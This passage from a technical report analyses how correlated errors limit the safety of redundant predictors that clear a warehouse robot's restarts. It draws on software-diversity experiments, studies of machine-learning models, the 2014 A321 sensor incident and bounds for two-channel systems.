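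To estimate what further predictors add, the designer has to assume how difficulty is distributed. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta-binomial distribution, in which difficulty follows a beta distribution. The beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the β of the beta-factor model. The average rate p and the correlation φ between two predictors' errors determine the curve. With the warehouse figures, most unsafe restarts are very easy and a few are hard.

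If k predictors have already cleared an unsafe restart, the chance that the next one clears it too is

(p(1 − φ) + kφ) / (1 − φ + kφ).

At φ = 0.1, the first predictor clears 0.1% of unsafe restarts. The second clears 10% of those, the third 18% of the ones still cleared, and the fourth 25%. The percentages rise because the cases that reach later predictors are harder, although all the predictors are equally good on their own. Multiplying these percentages gives the joint rates in the table, again per 10,000 unsafe restarts. The last column uses the beta-factor model with β = 10%, which also gives each pair of predictors a correlation of about 0.1.

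| Predictors | Beta-distributed difficulty, φ = 0.1 | Beta-distributed difficulty, φ = 0.3 | Beta-factor model, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

When the correlation between the predictors' errors (φ) is 0.1, two predictors give a rate twice the budget of 0.5 per 10,000, and three keep it well within budget. At φ = 0.3, three predictors clear 1.4 per 10,000, nearly three times the budget, and it takes five to bring the rate just below it. With three predictors, the check stays within budget up to a φ of about 0.17. These values of φ aren't comparable with the correlations between scores used earlier to choose thresholds.

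The first and last columns show how much depends on the assumed shape. Two predictors behave almost identically in both models, so testing one pair, however extensively, can't show the designer which model is right. With three predictors, however, the first model meets the budget and the last exceeds it by a factor of two. The difference comes from the hardest cases. The beta distribution allows for very hard restarts but none that defeats every possible predictor, whereas nearly all the hard restarts in the beta-factor model are of that kind. If no sensor can detect a person beneath the chassis, that situation has a difficulty of 1, and the beta distribution overstates what a third predictor adds.

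A designer who has tested only a pair should therefore claim only the pair's joint rate for the whole panel. To claim a lower rate, the designer must test the third predictor on the same cases. The most informative cases are the unsafe restarts that the first two both cleared, but there may be very few of them. At φ = 0.1, 100,000 unsafe cases would yield about ten.

### The price in false holds

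Every added predictor can also block safe restarts, 2% of them in the warehouse example. If N predictors make these errors independently, the check wrongly holds

1 − 0.98ᴺ

of all safe restarts. That gives 4.0% for two predictors, 5.9% for three, 7.8% for four and 18% for ten. For three predictors, the overlap can move the rate only between 2% and 6%. The independent figure is already close to the maximum, so the designer can plan for 6% without knowing anything about the overlap. For false clearances, the corresponding uncertainty was a factor of a million.

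The overlap in false holds is a poor guide to the overlap in false clearances. A dirty lens might hide the same leg from all three predictors, while reflections cause false holds in one, hanging straps in another and the robot's own shadow in the third. The check would then have the full 6% of false holds but give no more protection than a single predictor.

Each added predictor increases false holds steadily but prevents fewer false clearances than the last. With φ = 0.1, beta-distributed difficulty and independent false holds, the second predictor causes about 2,200 false holds for every false clearance it prevents, the third about 23,000 and the fourth about 135,000. At the 5 euros per false hold assumed earlier, preventing one false clearance costs about 11,000 euros with the second predictor, 115,000 with the third and 675,000 with the fourth. If every false clearance leads to an injury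 valued at 5 million euros, all three predictors are worth the delays they cause, though these figures exclude the cost of buying and certifying them.

Under the beta-factor model with β = 10%, the third predictor prevents almost no additional false clearances. For each one it avoids, it causes more than 2 million false holds, which cost about 12 million euros. The designer would do better to spend that money on a different sensor or on addressing whatever the predictors have in common.

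### When unanimity becomes weaker evidence

A joint false-clearance rate is the proportion of unsafe restarts that all the predictors clear. Somebody standing beside the robot may instead want to know how likely a restart is to be unsafe, given that all the predictors have cleared it. Beyond a certain number of predictors, further clearances can increase that probability.

Gunn and colleagues demonstrate this with a police line-up. They assume the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out in some way, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only 1 in 10,000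 line-ups is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Honest witnesses often disagree. Ten of them would all pick out a guilty suspect in only about one in 700 line-ups, but if the line-up were biased, all ten would pick the suspect about one time in three. Unanimity among ten witnesses is therefore a sign that the line-up was biased, in which case their agreement is not evidence of guilt.

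To do the same calculation for the warehouse, we have to assume a hidden fault. Suppose that in 5 of every 100,000 requests, all the predictors receive an old image of an empty aisle and clear the restart, whatever is in front of the robot. In all other requests, they err independently at their usual rates. As before, 1 in 100 requests is unsafe.

| Predictors that all clear | Unsafe restarts per million cleared | Share of false clearances due to the old image |
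|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.536 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.537 | more than 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.618 | practically all |

The second clearance reduces the risk twentyfold. The third doesn't reduce it further, and ten clearances are weaker evidence of safety than two. As in the line-up, this is because a larger share of unanimous clearances comes from the fault. Ten predictors hold 18% of safe restarts in normal operation, but none with the old image. The effect is much smaller than with witnesses because a working predictor clears a safe restart 98% of the time. Adding predictors leaves the number of unsafe restarts that get through at about 5 in 100,000, but reduces the number of safe restarts that the check clears.

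For a restart check, the levelling-off is therefore a bigger concern than the slight rise that follows it. The levelling-off also depends on how completely the fault blinds the predictors. When Gunn and colleagues let the faulty test keep a little accuracy in a variant of their model, confidence falls at first but later climbs towards certainty as results accumulate. Similarly, further predictors could still detect a person whose outline is partly visible in a dim image, but they could not get any new information from a frozen one.

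Gunn and colleagues compare their result to a rule in ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant they unanimously condemned. They suggest that decision rules should have an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. An upper limit would work poorly for a single restart, since three working predictors all clear about 94% of safe requests. It makes more sense over a longer period. If false holds are independent, the chance that three working predictors clear 100 safe requests in a row, about 50 hours of operation, is roughly 1 in 430. If their false holds always coincide, the chance of clearing 300 in a row is the same. A robot that goes that long without a hold may have been working in unusually easy conditions, but someone should check whether its predictors are still receiving live images.

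## What experiments show about shared errors

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often restart predictors wrongly clear the same unsafe restarts. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ran several programs or trained models on the same cases and counted the errors that coincided. Most of these experiments did not involve robots, and none measured false clearances of a restart.

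### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers relied on separately written programs before anyone had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. In the 1980s, for example, two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs' results differed. Like a restart check, that system let a danger through only if both programs missed it.

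*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

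Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had each failed independently at their average rate of 0.07%, the chance of even one such input in the million would have been less than one in a trillion.

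The experiment also somewhat supports Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs fail together because some inputs are hard. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### The objections and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of using several program versions, and his former students. They argued that the 1986 programs were developed casually, with no prescribed standards and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA with six programs, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

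Knight and Leveson argue in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then used a method close to UCLA's to produce 20 programs, and also found that they did not fail independently.

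Another objection was that several wrong programs do no harm if their wrong answers differ, because a voter can detect that there is no majority. Knight and Leveson reply that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. The dispute matters little for a restart check because a predictor can only clear or block, so two predictors that misjudge the same unsafe restart always give the same wrong answer.

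The argument about development quality is harder to settle because nobody at the time had compared development methods in a controlled experiment. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which one of the critics co-wrote, still calls the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

Neither side's figures suggest that redundancy is useless. In the 1986 experiment, majority voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.07% to 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced it to at most 0.00015%, roughly 27 times lower still.

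### The same specification, given to coding agents

AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code, make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used these agents to repeat the 1986 experiment. They made 69 attempts at the original specification, using different combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

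On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio understates the overlap because one poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, which inflates the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

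The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of the 121 combined programs from different agent systems. The main cause was a geometric shortcut. Two conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not prevent the mistake.

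Majority voting among three programs reduced the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131, a threefold improvement. Most of that improvement came from outvoting the one poor program. Voting improved the students' programs seventeenfold, but the comparison is only rough because the two experiments drew their test inputs differently.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report a broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covering 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. Among the rest, on average about 66% of the pairs written for a problem failed together significantly more often than chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 72%, and the average overlap score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 standard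 deviations above chance. Part of the rise in the score, perhaps most of it, comes from the larger number of edge-case tests, because the score grows with the number of tests and each problem had about 21 edge cases but only 10 ordinary tests. Any remaining increase would be worrying, because unsafe restarts resemble edge cases.

Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all three came from the same model, it achieved only 27%. Changing the language helped less than changing the model, and changing the wording of the prompt hardly helped. No combination beat the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems on which it had passed the basic tests. That last result does not apply when all predictors must agree, because adding a predictor can then never increase false clearances.

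Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 of the partly correct programs to see why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Risk predictors that err on different cases in a joint test could likewise share a flaw that might make them all err together on other cases.

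The twelve models did not include the largest available, and contest problems are much tidier than warehouse tasks. Nogueira and colleagues argue that clear, self-contained problems should make models' errors more independent, so errors on messier tasks are unlikely to be more independent than those in the study.

### Two learned models that agree on the wrong answer

Experiments on trained models are more relevant to restart predictors than experiments on programs, because a predictor fails because of what it learned from data, not because a person or model wrote a wrong instruction. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between two models that rate suspicious network traffic in four classes, from normal to high severity. Their system, ARAT, decides which alerts a security analyst should look at first.

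One model is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. The other is a nearest-neighbour model, which takes the most common rating among the five most similar past cases. The two methods have little in common, but both models used the same 175,341 training records and the same 30 measurements.

On 82,332 new cases, the forest was wrong 19.3% of the time and the nearest-neighbour model 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4% of the cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.612. When the forest was wrong, the nearest-neighbour model was also wrong about 69% of the time.

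The dangerous error in this task is rating an attack too low. When the two models disagree, ARAT takes the more severe rating, which is equivalent to the unanimity rule. The forest alone rated 3.76% of cases too low, and the pair rated 2.18% too low. The second model therefore corrected about 42% of the forest's dangerous errors and also rated the other 58% too low.

Taking the more severe of the two models' ratings still left 1,793 cases rated too low, and the models had agreed on 1,625 of them (90.6%). McDonnell and colleagues conclude that a system that calls a person only when its models disagree misses most dangerous errors. The percentage is this high partly because taking the more severe rating had already removed about 93% of the dangerous errors made under disagreement. That implies that agreement accounted for about 41% of the dangerous errors before this step. The warning still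 applies to a restart check that refers blocked requests to a person, because that person never sees the restarts that every predictor wrongly clears.

ARAT has one safeguard for such cases. If both models rate a case as normal but their combined probabilities are not close to certain, an analyst must review it. This sent 6.79% of all cases to analysts and reduced the underrated share to 1.70%, assuming the analysts are always right.

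McDonnell and colleagues also claim that better models make the problem worse, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. When they enlarged the forest from 200 to 500 trees, its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 80.7%, φ rose from 0.584 to 0.612, and the share of cases that the pair underrated rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. But they also cut the number of measurements from 37 to 30, which could have produced the rise by itself. On a second dataset, which covers hospital readmissions of patients with diabetes, φ rose only from 0.279 to 0.283, well within the margin of error.

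Their most useful result for a designer comes from replacing the nearest-neighbour model with a support vector machine, which separates classes by fitting a boundary between them. On the network data, φ fell from 0.612 to 0.518 and the share of underrated cases fell by 0.64 percentage points, although overall accuracy dropped from 79% to 73%. On the hospital data, the same substitution raised φ from 0.283 to 0.696 and the underrated share by 3.1 points. In that case, the support vector machine and the forest apparently misclassified the same noisy cases. Whether a different type of model makes different errors depends on the data, so the designer has to measure this on the task in question.

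### Object detectors in a driving simulator

Detecting people and vehicles in camera images is closer to what a restart predictor has to do. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared combinations of detectors on 2,000 images per camera from the driving simulator CARLA.

Nagao and Machida use two metrics. Coverage is the share of items that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. An item is either a real object or a false detection, and a detector gets a false detection right by not making it. They calculate each share per image and then average across images. They add versions either by running different detectors on the same camera image or by running one detector, YOLOv8n, on images from cameras mounted up to 0.6 metres to either side.

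| Versions | Different detectors: at least one right | Different detectors: all right | Different cameras: at least one right | Different cameras: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 66.7% | 88.6% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 62.8% | 90.3% | 68.7% |

When the versions use different detectors, adding a second version cuts the share of items that every version gets wrong from 19.4% to 9.6%, but adding a fifth cuts it only from 5.0% to 4.4%. Extra cameras help less. This comparison is somewhat biased against the cameras, because Nagao and Machida judged every image against object positions in the central view, and the same object appears in a slightly different place from the side.

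In a test of all 21 pairs and 35 triples of seven detectors, the best pair, FCOS and SSD, shared errors on 7.1% of items. Three versions of the YOLO detector shared errors on 13.1%, so two unlike detectors did better than three similar ones. SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors in the main comparison, yet it belonged to both the best pair and the best triple. It was also in the worst pair, with YOLOv5n, so its value depended on its partner. The errors of FCOS and SSD were still not independent, since their published scores imply that independent errors would have coincided on at most 3.9% of items, rather than 7.1%.

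Nagao and Machida recommend choosing a third detector that is seldom right at the same time as either of the first two, but their results include an exception. When the first two are FCOS and SSD, YOLOv5n is right at the same time as each of them less often than YOLOv11n is, yet adding YOLOv5n leaves more shared errors (6.3%) than adding YOLOv11n (5.9%). A detector may seldom be right at the same time as others simply because it is right less often overall.

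None of these percentages is a rate of false clearance. The coverage metric counts as shared errors both a person whom every detector misses, which could lead to a false clearance, and a nonexistent pallet that every detector reports, which would only cause a false hold. The restart rule corresponds to Nagao and Machida's "affirmative" voting, which keeps any object that at least one detector reports, and not, despite the name, to their "unanimous" voting, which keeps an object only if all the detectors report it. Under unanimous voting, a single detector that misses a person would remove that person from the result.

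### Shared training data and shared base models

The suppliers of three predictors may all start from the same public dataset or adapt the same large pre-trained model. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied both possibilities in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They work for the insurers Munich RE and Hartford Steam Boiler, which have an interest in whether many insured models could fail at once.

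Models of similar types made similar errors when trained on the same data. On a set of small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks (a type of neural network designed for images) were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other types. Error correlations were more widespread among eight language models adapted to classify financial news than among the image models. Withholding a different input from each model did not reduce the correlations much either. Eight models that predicted house prices, each missing one measurement, still had moderately to strongly correlated errors, because most of them kept the few measurements that mattered most.

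Li and colleagues adapted the same base models to several tasks and found that a base model that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This correlation between average scores doesn't show that two restart predictors adapted from one base model would miss the same worker. The samples were also small, with 500 test images per dataset, and the models had little tuning.

Research on language models suggests that the problem extends across developers. According to McDonnell and colleagues' summary, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models make highly correlated errors even when their architectures differ, and Goel and colleagues found the same year that capable models share blind spots, which weakens any scheme in which one model grades another. McDonnell and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers. One reports that dependence between models makes a panel of automated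 checkers approve too readily, and the other reports that adding more correlated models cannot reduce error below a certain floor. A restart check that uses language models as predictors would be directly exposed to these effects. One that uses small, specialised models might be less exposed, but the experiment with the forest and the nearest-neighbour model shows that small models can also overlap heavily.

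### Applying the measured overlaps to the warehouse

For a pair of warehouse predictors, the budget allows one to make about 5% of the same false clearances as the other. The table gives the corresponding percentage for each experiment, calculated from the published results. For the two programming experiments, the majority-vote figures are only enough to calculate a range.

| Experiment | Error rate of one version | Share of its errors that a second version also makes |
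|---|---|---|
| Students' programs, 1986 | 0.07% | 2–6% |
| Coding agents' programs, 2026 | 0.04% | 11–34% |
| Forest and nearest-neighbour model, all errors | 19% | 69% |
| Forest and nearest-neighbour model, attacks rated too low | 3.8% | 58% |
| Pairs of object detectors | 17–23% | 36–77% |

Only the students' programs come near the 5% limit. All the trained models are far above it, but they also err far more often than a predictor that clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts. Nobody knows whether the overlap would shrink as errors become rarer. The programming experiments do not answer this, because the agents' programs failed less often than the students' but their failures overlapped more.

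The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. McDonnell and colleagues report that joint errors were 3.5 times as frequent as independence predicts. If two warehouse predictors had the same ratio, they would both clear 3.5 unsafe restarts in a million, well within the budget of 50. With the same φ of 0.612, they would both clear about 610, twelve times the budget. The reported ratio is low only because the models err so often. At an error rate of 19%, even two identical models would err together only about five times as often as independence predicts, but at 0.1% the factor could reach 1,000. A supplier's low ratio from a test with frequent errors therefore shows very little about predictors that rarely err.

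The models in these experiments went through nothing comparable to certification, which would certainly remove some errors, but perhaps not the shared ones. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. If that also holds for people who stage dangerous restarts for a certification test, the errors left after certification will overlap more than the errors it removes.

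## Finding and reducing the causes of shared errors

Two predictors that clear the same unsafe restart often share something, such as a camera, a dataset or a sentence in a specification. A designer can find many of these links by reviewing the design documents before any joint test, while changing a supplier or a sensor is still cheap.

### An inventory of what the predictors share

The inventory is a table with a column for each predictor and a row for each thing the predictors depend on. The designer works through it in four steps.

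1. Enter the exact item in every cell: the camera's serial number, the version of the dataset, the name of the base model. Two suppliers may use different names for the same thing.
2. Mark every item that two or more predictors share. Treat an empty cell as a match, because a supplier that won't name its base model may have used the same one as its competitors.
3. For each mark, describe an unsafe restart that all the affected predictors would clear if the shared item had a fault or a gap.
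4. Estimate what fraction of unsafe restarts are like that, and compare it with the false-clearance budget.

For the warehouse predictors, the third step might produce these entries.

| Shared item | How the predictors could all clear the same unsafe restart |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A foot beside the rear wheel is outside the view of the one camera they all use |
| Training data | The recordings come from day shifts, and nobody in them is kneeling |
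| Labels | The labelling firm told its staff to ignore people who are mostly hidden |
| Pretrained base model | It barely distinguishes dark clothing from a dark floor, and later training didn't correct this |
| Simulator | Simulated people always stand upright and never touch the robot |
| Written specification | It counts harm only in front of the robot, so a load that swings out behind is never "unsafe" |
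| Computer | A memory fault gives every predictor the same old image |
| Supplier | The supplier's image-resizing code cuts off the bottom edge, where the feet are |
| Certification tests | Every assessor used the same upright dummy, so no test exposed the missed cases |
| Maintenance | A technician remounts all the sensors slightly too high after a repair |
| Software that feeds the predictors | The tracking program deletes a person it has lost sight of |

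Suppose 1 in 500 unsafe restarts involves a person in the front camera's blind spot. If all three predictors depend on that camera, they will clear nearly all of these restarts, and the check's error rate will be about forty times its limit of 1 in 20,000. A flaw in a base model that only two of the predictors use is less serious, because the third can still block the restart.

The last two rows are easy to forget because they may not appear in any supplier's documents. As an example of the last row, Bloomfield and colleagues built a toy car with one steering model for straights, another for corners, and a third model that chose between them. This worked better than a single model in offline tests, but the third model sometimes chose the wrong steering model.

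An inventory can't reveal every cause of shared errors. The students in the 1986 experiment worked separately but struggled with the same parts of the problem, so predictors with no marked row in the inventory may still miss the same badly lit worker.

### The frozen sensors of November 2014

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board lost 4,000 feet after two of its angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same wrong value, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German air-accident investigation bureau. These sensors are small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a limit, which falls as the aircraft flies faster.

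About eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao, sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°. This had no effect until the aircraft was fast enough for the limit to fall to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute even though he was pulling the stick back. The captain took over and levelled off with the stick pulled fully back, and the crew had to keep pulling for almost an hour.

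The two frozen sensors outvoted the third only after the dive had begun. Until then, the computers used only sensors 1 and 2 in the calculation, as they did whenever they accepted both. The computers also compared each sensor with the mean of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. About a minute into the dive, they rejected sensor 3, which was not frozen, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary. When two sensors agree, the one that differs is always farthest from the mean, even if it is correct. If the two frozen sensors show 4.5° and the third correctly shows 1.5°, the mean is 3.5°, so the correct reading is twice as far from it as the frozen ones.

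The rejection also misled the crew. The aircraft's fault system reported a problem with sensor 3, so they switched off its data unit, which changed nothing. They could release the stick only after technicians on the ground looked at all three readings and suggested switching off the unit for one of the frozen sensors.

If the computers had needed all three sensors to show an excessive angle before pushing the nose down, the third sensor would presumably have prevented the dive. But in a real stall, the same rule would disable the protection if one sensor were stuck at a low value. In an aircraft, neither pushing the nose down nor leaving it alone is safe by default, whereas a robot can usually stand still safely. If two warehouse predictors receive a frozen image of an empty aisle and the third receives a live image of a worker, the unanimity rule keeps the robot stopped, while majority voting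 would let it restart.

That advantage disappears if the software may discard a predictor for disagreeing. Dropping the third predictor and requiring the other two to agree would repeat the A321's error. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose such a mechanism for AI systems in general: several models vote, and a supervisor flags or restarts any model that deviates too often from the rest. In one of their examples, four of a car's modules classify an object as a plastic bag, a fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. They treat the fifth module as wrong, but the votes would be the same if the other four were wrong.

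Requiring all the sensors to agree would not have helped on an Airbus A330 whose angle-of-attack sensors all jammed during a climb. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, suspected that the cone-shaped plates fitted with the sensors caused the jamming. On the A320 family, plates of a similar design had replaced flat ones on sensors from two manufacturers, so an airline that mixed the two makes would still have had the same weakness on every sensor. Maintenance can also create a shared fault. In a 2008 A320 accident near Perpignan, two sensors froze because water had entered them during rinsing three days earlier, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

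The official remedy for the A321 was to install a better sensor model rather than a mix of models. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to replace the affected captain's and first officer's sensors with another maker's model, which appeared less susceptible to bad weather. The old type could stay in the standby position. This change makes both main sensors less likely to freeze at once, but they are still identical, so a weakness in the new model could affect both.

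### What a second copy protects against

Many safety systems use two identical channels. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, describe a system that uses two identical computers to look for people near a robot. Each computer has its own memory, power supply and watchdog timer, which is a circuit that forces a safe state if the software stops responding. Each also monitors the other's voltages and regular "heartbeat" messages.

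Huang and colleagues deliberately caused four kinds of fault. The system detected a hung AI processor in 2 milliseconds, a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds and a lost heartbeat in 52 milliseconds. It took about two seconds to detect a sensor fault, because they had set a long delay to avoid false alarms. Two seconds is most of the time the warehouse robot takes to complete a four-metre motion.

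None of these tests involved a person the detector fails to recognise. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly the system processed scenes with a partly hidden worker, but not how often it missed the worker. Two computers that run the same model on the same image will normally make the same mistake. Two copies of a warehouse predictor would therefore still clear 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts, even if the hardware never failed. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems were so similar to the primary systems that they failed in the same way.

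Under the unanimity rule, a second copy of the same predictor also adds less protection against hardware faults than it would without that rule. A crashed computer returns no score, and if the check treats a missing score as a block, the robot stays stopped with or without the copy. The copy helps mainly when a fault produces a falsely low score. Two different predictors on separate computers also protect against that, and against some model errors.

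### Different physical sensing

Adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle is probably the most valuable change a designer can make, because no model can detect a person who leaves no trace in its input. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, Bell (2019) assessed a large orchard robot and concluded that its safety functions needed performance level d or e. He proposed several layers of different sensors to reduce common-cause failures.

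His most robust detector of people used the strength of laser reflections to find high-visibility vests. In his tests, it detected everyone wearing a vest within 4 metres. It would complement the camera model in Negri's analysis well, because that model performs poorly on people in yellow vests. But only the camera model would protect a visitor without a vest, so the site would have to enforce vest-wearing or add another sensor.

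The designer has to test whether one sensor covers the other's gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues fitted a golf cart with a laser scanner to catch obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the scanner failed to detect one such obstacle or misjudged its distance, and the team moved the obstacle to where the scanner could detect it. The problem had not appeared in simulation, where the team had used only the laser data from the 30 degrees directly ahead to keep the simulation fast enough.

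Different sensors may also share a physical weakness. Dust and steam can degrade both cameras and laser scanners, and a bent mounting bracket misaligns everything attached to it. A pressure-sensitive strip around the chassis shares few of these problems. It also responds when a person touches the robot, even if the cameras and scanners have missed them.

### Separate data, tools and teams

Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend using different training data, model designs and development tools, and separating the testing team from the developers. Based on experiments with conventional software, they estimate that adding a different version cuts the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. For the warehouse, that would reduce the false-clearance rate from 1 in 1,000 to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The budget lies inside this range, so the designer can't tell from the average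 gain whether two predictors are enough.

Separate teams produce different predictors only if they work differently. If three teams record the same warehouse during the same day shifts, their datasets will have the same gaps. The designer could instead ask one team to stage many scenes with people lying or crouching, another to concentrate on poor light, and a third to concentrate on unusual loads. Each team still needs a reasonable sample of everything else. Dividing one modest dataset into three would make every predictor less accurate, and the extra errors could cancel the benefit of separation.

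All the predictors must use the same definition of harm, because their scores must refer to the same event. If that definition leaves out people beneath the robot, predictors built by separate teams will all leave them out too. The remedy for this row of the inventory is a review by people who did not write the definition, preferably including someone who works on the warehouse floor.

### A simple check that may be perfect

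A check without any learned component can be simple enough to analyse completely. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider two channels, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. Channel A is an ordinary complex channel with a known failure rate. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it is "possibly perfect": it may never fail at all. Then

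P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

If A is a warehouse predictor and B has a 5% chance of being imperfect, the joint false-clearance rate is at most 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000, which equals the budget. If A is a panel of predictors that together clear 1 in 10,000 unsafe restarts, a 50% chance that B is perfect is enough to meet the same budget.

Unlike the product of two ordinary predictors' failure rates, this bound holds even if some restarts are harder than others. This is because whether B has a fault doesn't vary from one restart to the next, and A's failure on a particular restart doesn't change the chance that B has one. The formula uses "≤" because it assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails on every restart that A fails on.

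"Perfect" has to mean that B blocks every unsafe restart, not just that its code follows its specification. If B blocks a restart only when the laser scanner measures an object in the robot's path, it will miss a person beneath the chassis even if its code is flawless. B is then certainly imperfect, and the bound is no lower than A's failure rate. The designer can add hardware that detects people beneath the chassis, or limit the claim of perfection to restarts when nobody is there and have a person inspect the floor around the robot.

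Tests can help engineers estimate the probability that a check is perfect. Suppose they initially think B is 80% likely to be perfect and assume that an imperfect B would clear at least 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts. If B then blocks 3,000 independent unsafe restarts without an error, Bayes' rule raises the 80% to about 99%. This result still depends on the initial 80%, which is a judgement. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues look for cautious ways to support claims about the probability that a check is perfect in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*.

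A fault that affects one in a million unsafe restarts would almost certainly go undetected in those 3,000 tests, though it would add at most one in a million to the joint rate. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by the same researchers, therefore studies channels that are only "quasi-perfect". It restricts the original bound to cases where B is simple enough, which in practice rules out a neural network.

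A subtler difficulty is that the assessor knows neither probability exactly. As Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, explain, the bound applies at the "aleatory" level, where both probabilities are fixed. Doubts about the two may go together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard analysis behind both channels is poor:

| Hazard analysis | Chance | A's failure rate | Chance that B is imperfect | Product |
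|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.05% | 2% | 0.001% |
| Poor | 10% | 0.55% | 32% | 0.176% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 5% | 0.0185% |

The averages are the same as before, but the average product is almost four times the budget. Having different people analyse the hazards for each channel would weaken this link.

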